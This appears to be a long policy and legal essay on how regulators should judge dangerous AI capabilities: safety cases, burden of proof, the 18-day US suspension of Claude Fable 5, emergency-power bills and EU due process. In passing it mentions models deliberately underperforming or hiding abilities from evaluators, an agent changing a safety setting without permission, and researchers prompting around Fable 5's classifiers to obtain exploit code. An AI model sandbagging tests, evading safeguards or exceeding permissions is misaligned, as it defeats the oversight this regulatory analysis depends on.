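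METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not at OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge when a test breaks down, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model was being judged.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says the company was checking for confidential information and that the review changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator with the duty to produce evidence would be in a weak position if its best source worked under such a contract.

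### "Cannot rule out" and the safety case

When Anthropic and OpenAI treated models as dangerous because they could not rule out a capability, they put the burden of persuasion on themselves. But "could not rule out" does not specify a standard of proof. Taken literally, it would cover almost every model, since no test excludes every possibility. In practice, each company decides how much doubt is enough. The cost rule could set the standard. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer would have ruled out a capability once the evidence put its probability below 4.8%.

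*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would place the burden of persuasion on developers by law. Governments would decide which outcomes are intolerable, and developers would have to demonstrate safety with documented tests and structured arguments. The proposal also calls for governments to build the capacity to evaluate those claims, which matters because the burden means little if they can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

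The safety case is the usual form for such a demonstration. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early ones to rely on "inability arguments", which claim that a system is safe because it does not cross any dangerous capability threshold. To make this argument, a developer has to justify where the thresholds lie and show that the tests measured what they were supposed to and that the results hold outside the tests. The argument will stop working once models cross the thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards will keep people from using the dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. An inability argument therefore bears directly on whether a model has crossed a threshold, while an argument about safeguards bears on what should happen after that has been determined.

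A developer can support a bounded claim about what a model can't do, even though the next prompt might always succeed. For example, the biology trial found that an effect larger than 2.62 times was unlikely on a typical task for the models and users it studied. Engineers use a simple version of the same reasoning. If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

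Such a bound is useful only if it matches the threat. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so the 300 failures would give little assurance against a patient attacker. The bound also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used, and it fails if the model underperformed on purpose. A regulator could ask developers to state who the user is, how hard testers tried to elicit the capability, how many attempts the claim covers and when it expires. The objection would still hold for dangers that nobody has thought to test.

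Even a good safety case leaves some doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that these arguments are rarely purely deductive, and that it helps a decision-maker to know how much confidence a claim deserves and where the main doubts lie. Under the cost rule, the decision-maker should compare that estimate of confidence with the threshold.

### Chemicals with and without data

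Chemicals regulators have faced the same choice for decades, and American and European law settled it differently. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies did not routinely have to test their chemicals. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests, it generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, so a company that knew little about its product was relatively safe from regulation. In the law's first three decades, the agency required testing for only about 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its work under the law.

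The EPA also had to justify any restriction. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but held that the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate, or properly weighed the costs and the dangers of the substitutes. They harshly criticised it for defending spending $23.7 million to save, statistically, less than a third of a life.

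The agency made little further use of this power until 2016, when Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome rule. In 2024, the agency banned the last form of asbestos still in use in the United States. An AI regulator with overwhelming evidence that a model had crossed a threshold could still lose if the law also made it prove that every alternative to its chosen remedy was inadequate. The EU Act avoids some of this burden by attaching a fixed set of duties to the class.

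The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, follows the principle of "no data, no market", under which missing safety data prevent a company from selling a substance. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must generally register it before selling it, and must provide more safety data for larger volumes. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the final deadline for existing chemicals in 2018.

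Registration mostly gives companies the duty to produce evidence. The European Chemicals Agency checks every file for completeness but examines only some in depth, and German authorities have found that many files for high-volume chemicals lacked the required data. If EU authorities want to restrict a registered substance, they still have to show an unacceptable risk. A company has to persuade them only when it seeks authorisation for certain substances of very high concern, by showing that it adequately controls the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists.

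AI law could divide the burden in the same way. Every developer above a compute threshold would have to submit specified test results, with safeguards off, before release, and developers of the most worrying models would also have to persuade the regulator. The comparison with chemicals is weaker on the science, because chemists have standard tests for toxicity, while an AI model's test results can change with better prompting. Without agreed test methods, developers could be required to produce a lot of data that doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

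### The precautionary principle in EU courts

EU law also has a general precautionary principle, which lets a regulator act against a risk while the science is still uncertain. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's ban on exports of British beef during the epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease". It ruled that EU institutions may protect human health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. The courts have put limits on the principle, however.

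The main limits come from a case that the drug company Pfizer lost in 2002. The EU had banned one of its antibiotics from animal feed, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although the EU's own scientific committee did not think the evidence justified a ban. The EU's lower court upheld the ban, ruling that an institution may depart from its scientists' advice if it gives reasons of comparable scientific quality. But the institution must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and it may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, a minimum standard of evidence that the cost formula lacks.

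The precautionary principle does not automatically put the burden of proof on companies. In a 2019 case about weedkillers containing glyphosate, the Court of Justice accepted a system in which the applicant supplies the safety studies for its own pesticide, since the applicant must prove that the product is safe. Authorities still have to assess those studies objectively and consider other reliable evidence. Once the Commission has approved a pesticide, however, it must show why the approval no longer stands if it wants to restrict the product. The lower court held this in 2018, in a case about insecticides that can harm bees. New scientific knowledge that undermined the original assessment was enough, without proof that the products had caused the harm. A regulator could treat a finding that a model is below a threshold the same way, and withdraw it when better elicitation shows that the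 earlier tests were too weak.

No EU court appears to have applied the precautionary principle to the AI Act. The principle grew out of health and environmental law, so it would fit a decision about biological weapons better than one based on a model's reach in the market. It could help the Commission defend a decision based on incomplete evidence, but it could not replace the Act's criteria for the systemic-risk class. A 13% chance that a model doubles a novice's success rate is an uncertain risk but not a purely hypothetical one. Precautionary measures are also provisional, so the Commission would have to review its decision once results from a trial of newer models were available.

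## Emergency decisions before the full review

An interim determination is a temporary finding that takes effect before the full review is finished. A regulator needs one when waiting would defeat the purpose of the review, for instance when criminals are using a new model to break into hospital networks and testing its capabilities would take a month. Because the finding rests on limited evidence, the law should limit its use. The law should define what counts as an emergency, name who decides, set a lower standard of proof, give the finding an expiry date and require a prompt hearing afterwards.

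The lower standard of proof is hard to justify without the expiry date. Suppose that suspending a harmless model wastes $50 million a day, and that leaving a dangerous one on the market would soon cause an irreversible net loss of $10 billion. A ten-day suspension risks wasting $500 million, so under the cost rule for doubtful cases it is worth ordering if the chance of danger is above about 4.8%. A 180-day suspension risks wasting $9 billion, so it is worth ordering only if the chance is above about 47%. An official who thinks the chance is 10% should therefore suspend the model for ten days, but should not extend the suspension to six months without better evidence. The hearing gives the developer a chance to supply that evidence.

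### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a small group of trusted partners received it, for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, which has classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

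On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", wherever located, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

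The government has not published the assessment behind the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office.

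The order appears to have depended on a judgement about capability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so the question was whether Amazon's technique gave the public access to that ability through Fable 5. Anthropic's tests suggested that it did not. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but CAISI could have repeated the comparison, and Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government still had some reason for concern, since a bypass found within three days of launch might have been the first of several.

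The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

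Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again. Spencer Fane points out that the letter did not define the criteria for doing so or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay casts doubt on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, because a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code.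 But it notes that the government could argue that rivals can use those answers to train their own models. A legal software company that had lost access sued in late June.

The letter therefore named who would decide but gave no trigger, standard of proof, expiry date or hearing. Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Six days after the order, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to ask for an explanation (Duncan, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the order a de facto licensing regime and argued that Congress urgently needed to legislate.

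### Grounded aircraft and workplace emergencies

Aviation regulators have long experience of acting before they know the full cause of a danger. In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within ten days. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the American fleet and other countries followed. The aircraft returned to service about three months later with a redesigned battery system, although investigators had not yet found the root cause. Similarly, in the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's new classifier gave the government a reason to lift the order while the wider questions about safeguards stayed open.

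The FAA was slower with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash in October 2018, it ordered changes to pilots' instructions but let the aircraft keep flying. An internal analysis estimated that as many as 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's life if nobody fixed the problem. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding it, then did so the next day, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. The order lasted 20 months. An emergency power therefore doesn't guarantee early action if officials wait for something close to proof. AI regulators would also have less evidence, because a model may be only a few days old and have no operating record comparable to an aircraft type's.

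American workplace law shows how courts treat emergency rules that rest on weak evidence or stretched authority. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard without public comment if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It must replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983. Companies or other groups challenged six of them in court, and the courts fully upheld only one.

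The last of the nine concerned asbestos. OSHA estimated in 1983 that a stricter exposure limit would save at least 80 lives over six months. A federal appeals court blocked the limit the following year, finding that the estimate was too uncertain to justify skipping public comment. An official who suspended an AI model based on a forecast from test scores could face the same criticism.

The Supreme Court blocked a later emergency standard for a different reason. In November 2021, OSHA required large employers, with about 84 million workers in total, to make their workers get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. In January 2022, the Court ruled that the challengers were likely to win because Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, not public health in general. The Court could reach that conclusion without doubting that the virus was dangerous. The Fable 5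 order was open to a similar challenge because it used a power over exports to address a flaw in a product that Americans were also using.

### When the hearing can come afterwards

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process usually entitles people to a hearing before the government takes their property, but the Supreme Court has long accepted exceptions for urgent dangers. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the city tried to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that its inspectors considered rotten. The Court ruled that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, because the food could have harmed people in the meantime and the owner could sue for damages if the inspectors were wrong.

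In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a mining operation immediately if it threatened public safety or the environment. The law had nearly everything a sound interim determination needs. It defined the danger in some detail, required an answer within five days to a request for temporary relief, and made a stop order expire after 30 days unless officials held a hearing near the mine.

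The Court has also found a later hearing inadequate. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing, since the test gave it probable cause. But state law did not guarantee a quick hearing afterwards, and officials could take 30 days to rule after it. The trainer could have served his whole punishment before anyone decided whether he deserved it, so the Court held the suspension unconstitutional.

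These cases suggest that an agency could lawfully suspend an AI model before hearing from its developer if the danger were urgent and a real hearing followed quickly. The 18-day Fable 5 suspension was about as long as the horse trainer's, and a developer can permanently lose customers in that time. However, a court might defer more to a decision about national security than to one about horse racing.

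### Three proposals in Washington

Members of Congress have introduced two bills that would create emergency powers over AI models, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. None was law by late November 2026.

| | June letter on Fable 5 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (provisional order) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None stated | A listed kind of incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk, from a listed cause, of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
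| Decider | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Proof | None stated | None stated | A preliminary determination | Not reported |
| Expiry | None | None | 45 days at most | Not reported |
| Hearing | None | A petition to the same department, then an appeals court | An expedited hearing in the department | A judge must approve first |

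Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. The sponsor's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order any proportionate measure, from suspending a single user to shutting down the whole system. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. At the maximum penalty, a company that earned exactly $500 million would owe that full amount after 25 days.

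The bill's trigger depends on an incident rather than on a model's capability. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, but the bill's text requires that an incident "has occurred". One qualifying incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Evidence that a model could coach a novice through making a weapon would not be enough. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so a model that hid its abilities from evaluators would not qualify. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

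In another respect, the trigger is very broad. It includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and the bill sets no minimum harm for this. An agent changing a safety setting without permission might be enough. A developer could reasonably object if the department issued an order with no end date on that basis. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days. The developer could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill does not require the department to give written reasons, so the judges might have little to review.

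The emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to the mining law. The Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order before making a full finding. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and must explain in writing if the danger leaves no time for this. The order must state what would end it. It also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by releasing a slightly altered copy.

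A developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it was adequate. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

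The bill's weak point is that no court could review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary withdrew the provisional order or let it lapse, that review would never happen. An order as short as the Fable 5 suspension could therefore avoid court review, except through a constitutional challenge to the power itself. Letting a court review the order after the internal hearing, whether or not a final order followed, would fix this without delaying the first response.

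### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill, after Politico obtained a copy. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It could do so only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

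A judge could act quickly, because federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the harm is immediate. Such an order normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. In the Fable 5 case, the department would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's technique gave attackers something that weaker models did not. But a judge has no staff to test a model and would depend on each side's experts. The FRONTIER Act gives its verifiers 72 hours from the moment they conclude that the risk is imminent, which also leaves a gap because the clock does not run during the assessment.

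Anthropic would gain from these limits, both as a company the bill would regulate and as the target of the June order. A ban on action by other agencies might have prevented that order, though that would depend on whether the final wording treated an export licence as a suspension. When Amodei called in June for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The draft's scope weakens that accusation, because small competitors would be exempt from the duties. Anthropic's June framework, on which the draft is based, covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research spending exceeds $1 billion a year, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety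 Bill* (2026).

Critics who want stronger rules have better arguments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes how high the damage thresholds are. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives almost the same figures for the FRONTIER Act, so the thresholds do not explain the difference between the two bills. The larger difference in an emergency is that one bill would let the Secretary act alone and the other would require a judge. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on this scale, but the test concerns a foreseeable risk, so the government would not have to wait for one.

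The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Democrats have largely resisted weakening the laws in California, Illinois and New York, while technology groups complain that differing state rules are too costly to follow. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law.

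### What the European Commission can do in a hurry

The EU AI Act does not expressly give the Commission interim powers over general-purpose models, but two other EU laws give it such powers over online platforms. Under Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order interim measures against a very large platform when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to its users. Article 24 of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large companies called gatekeepers, requires a risk of "serious and irreparable" damage to a gatekeeper's users. Under both laws, the Commission must have opened formal proceedings, but it needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. The measures last for a set period, which the Commission may renew.

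Even the threat of interim measures can work quickly. On 22 April 2024, the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, because it feared the programme was addictive. TikTok suspended it in the EU two days later and afterwards agreed to withdraw it permanently.

For AI models, the Commission has to rely on Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request a withdrawal or recall without testing the model first. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

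The Commission could probably act against a dangerous model within days and hold a hearing afterwards. But the AI Act sets no lower standard of proof for urgent decisions and no date when they expire, so a developer could argue that the Commission needed a full case from the start. A qualified alert from the scientific panel might not speed this up, because the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to respond.

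The AI Act is clearer about AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Article 79 tells national authorities to take "provisional measures" against a dangerous system if its operator does not correct the problem in time. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. Because the AI Office now supervises systems whose maker also built the model, it might be able to use a similar power against a chatbot while investigating the underlying model. Such a measure would not stop other companies from offering the same model in their own products. An interim power modelled on Article 70 of the Digital Services Act would cover the model itself and would include a standard of proof and an expiry date.

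## What hearing the developer is owed

A regulator should hear the developer before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, unless an emergency means the hearing has to come afterwards. The decision may have serious consequences for the developer, and the developer may be able to correct the regulator on facts such as which version the testers used or whether the answer key contained mistakes.

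Lawyers usually divide a fair procedure into parts that follow one another:

| Part | What it means for a capability finding |
|---|---|
| Notice | The regulator tells the developer which model version it is examining, under which threshold, and what duties may follow |
| The case to be met | It states what it thinks the model can do, for what kind of user, and which results support this |
| Access to the evidence | The developer, or experts acting for it, can see the prompts, tools, scores and scoring rules |
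| Time to answer | The developer has long enough to repeat the disputed tests |
| Impartial decider | The person who decides has no stake in the result and did not run the tests |
| Reasons | The regulator explains how the results meet the threshold and answers the developer's main objections |
| Protection of trade secrets | Rivals do not learn the developer's code, methods or unpublished results from the case |
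| Review | A court or separate body can overturn the finding while it still matters |

A regulator that has done its work properly can provide most of this with little extra effort. Giving the developer access to the evidence is harder, because evidence about a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous.

### Keeping the test secret

The questions and correct answers in a test of whether a model can coach someone through making a weapon contain part of that coaching. If the regulator gives the test to the developer, the material may leak. The developer could also train the model to fail those particular questions, which would lower its next score without removing the ability. Even an honest developer might spoil the test by accidentally including the questions in its training data.

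But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and a developer that saw only the final figure could not challenge that decision. The regulator can safely disclose most of the method, including the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the tools the model had, while keeping the questions secret.

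The regulator could disclose a random sample of the questions. Suppose the threshold is 225 correct answers out of 300, and a model is marked correct on 240. The regulator shows the developer 60 of those 240 answers. If the developer proves that six were wrong, the best estimate of the true total falls to 216, which is below the threshold. If it finds only one mistake, the estimate is 236 and the finding stands. Four mistakes would put the estimate at 224, close enough to the threshold that neutral experts should check the other 180 answers. The regulator would have to replace the 60 questions it had revealed but could reuse the rest.

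Alternatively, the regulator could show everything to outside experts who act for the developer and promise not to pass it on. These experts could check the answer key, but they couldn't ask the developer's engineers whether a strange result is plausible without revealing the question.

### What EU law guarantees

Under the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU institutions must act impartially, hear people before taking an individual measure that would harm them, let them see their file, and give reasons. The Court of Justice applied similar principles to a technical decision in 1991, after the Commission refused to exempt from customs duty an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported from Japan. The Commission had relied on experts who thought that European manufacturers made an equivalent. The Court held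 the decision invalid because the expert group lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, the university had had no chance to put its case, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. It accepted that the Commission has wide discretion on technical questions, and considered procedural rights all the more important for that reason. A developer could likewise challenge a finding about laboratory biology if the officials had consulted no biologist.

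Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, adds further protections by applying the product safety rules. These rules usually give a company at least ten working days to respond, and they require an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Lawmakers designed the ten-day minimum for ordinary products. An independent evaluation of a model often needs 20 business days, so the Commission would have to allow more time in any case that depended on new tests.

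Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and others who help to apply the Act, to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, but also public security and the effectiveness of investigations, so the Commission could use it to withhold test questions from a developer. The Commission may request only the data it strictly needs, and must store it securely.

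The most detailed rules apply when the European Commission wants to fine a developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets them out, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations, which may run to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The April draft allowed only 14 days. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The final text lets a developer request an extension.

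After the preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. A few lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can see the unredacted file if they agree not to share it. CCIA Europe worried that even this could expose source code to a rival's advisers. The Commission can withhold a document from these outside experts in exceptional circumstances. Access excludes confidential information and internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so a developer might not see the deliberations behind a qualified alert.

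The regulation covers model evaluations and fines but not designation under Article 52. A developer that the Commission wants to place in the systemic-risk class must rely on the Charter, Article 94 and the right to send arguments with its notification. These give it a hearing but no fixed procedure for seeing the Commission's file. The difference is partly justified, because a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover and a designation mainly brings extra work. But designation is the decision that depends on capability, so the Commission would do well to apply the regulation's procedure to it too.

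The Commission may tell a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to its model. This keeps the test questions secret, but it leaves the developer with no record of what the testers did, which could cause trouble in a later hearing. CCIA Europe objected that companies need those logs for security. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep a complete record either, so a developer could fairly ask for one, held under seal, before it has to answer the results.

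The other rule concerns impartiality. The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel to test a model directly, so a scientist who voted for an alert could later test whether it was right. The final text lets the developer raise concerns about an expert, but an objection ends the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. Barring scientists from testing a model they voted to flag would avoid the problem.

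The regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power over models that the AI Act does not expressly provide. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement. A model's capability alone does not meet that test, because being capable does not breach the Act. The clause sets no expiry date and provides no hearing of its own, though Article 94 of the Act would probably still entitle the developer to a prompt hearing afterwards. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to remove the clause, arguing that an implementing regulation cannot create powers missing from the law it implements. The Commission kept it, and a court may have to settle the point.

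### How much process the US Constitution requires

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out a test for what hearing the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee requires. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him an in-person hearing. The Court weighed three factors: what the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help; and how much that safeguard would burden the government. The Court ruled against Eldridge because such cases depended mostly on written medical reports, which he could answer in writing, and he could have a full hearing later.

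Suppose that an American agency has tested a model that is already on sale, concludes that it has crossed the weapons threshold, and wants to ban it. The three factors might look like this:

1. *The developer's loss.* A wrongful ban costs $50 million a day and lasts 90 days until a later hearing corrects it, for a total of $4.5 billion.
2. *The risk of error.* The agency's finding is wrong in 10% of such cases. Two weeks of written argument before the ban would catch half of the mistakes, so hearing the developer first avoids an average loss of 5% of $4.5 billion, or $225 million.
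3. *The government's interest.* The model stays on sale for two more weeks and may do harm.

If the expected harm in those two weeks is below $225 million, the agency should hear the developer first. If it is higher, the agency should act first and hold the hearing promptly afterwards. If the model is not yet on sale, the developer could remove most of the danger by agreeing to wait. If the finding led only to $100 million of extra testing, hearing the developer first would save about $5 million on average, so an exchange of letters might be enough.

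Judges do not do calculations like these, and nobody knows how often capability tests are wrong. To be owed a hearing, the developer must also have lost something the Constitution protects, and damage to its reputation alone is not enough. A finding that a model can help build weapons would probably qualify if it came with a ban on selling the model. A finding that only added a reporting duty might not.

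*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned access to the evidence. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace the US Navy used. After the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed the purchase, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had been able to make its case to the committee, but nobody had told it what evidence it had to answer. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Ralls should have received notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could keep classified material secret.

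The D.C. Circuit took the same approach in August 2026, when it considered the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a technology company, as a "Chinese military company". Before officials label an organisation a security risk, they must disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written answer, unless they can show a particular need for urgency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied on the Hesai ruling nine days later. These cases would help an AI developer most when the tests were unclassified. A finding based on classified knowledge of nuclear weapons could leave the developer with little more than a summary.

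### Reasons and the limits of deference

A regulator can hold a long hearing and still reach a badly reasoned decision. In December 2014, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators, designated the insurer MetLife as a company whose distress could threaten the financial system. The designation put MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision. The Council had examined MetLife for more than a year, and the company had submitted thousands of pages and argued its case in person.

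A federal judge rescinded the designation in March 2016, in *MetLife v. FSOC*. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress and did not admit that it had changed its approach. It also had not properly supported its predictions of losses elsewhere in the financial system, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018.

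An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it promised in its guidance to consider how likely a model's safeguards were to fail, then assumed that they would fail without explaining the change. The Commission avoids this by stating in its guidelines that safeguards do not count against classification. The MetLife case also shows that strict review can lead a regulator to drop other designations. By the end of 2018, the Council had removed the label from the three other companies it had designated, though the ruling was not the only cause, since one of them had shrunk and a new administration had taken office.

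In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the 40-year practice of judges accepting any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view informative. If Congress has given an agency discretion, the courts check that the agency stays within the limits.

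If the FRONTIER Act became law and the Commerce Secretary decided that an "imminent" catastrophic risk included one expected within two years, a court would decide for itself whether the word could mean that. It would defer more to the Secretary on whether a model's test results show a danger in that period, because *Loper Bright* left the older, more deferential standards in place for judgements of fact and policy. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The agency still has to consider the important evidence and explain its conclusion. Congress could therefore give an AI regulator more discretion by expressly authorising it to define the threshold, rather than leaving the courts to interpret a vague word.

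### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important American litigation of 2026 about labelling an AI company concerned a contract dispute. The Pentagon never found that Anthropic's Claude had crossed a capability threshold, but the courts had to decide what notice and reasons the government owed an AI developer before imposing a damaging label, and they disagreed.

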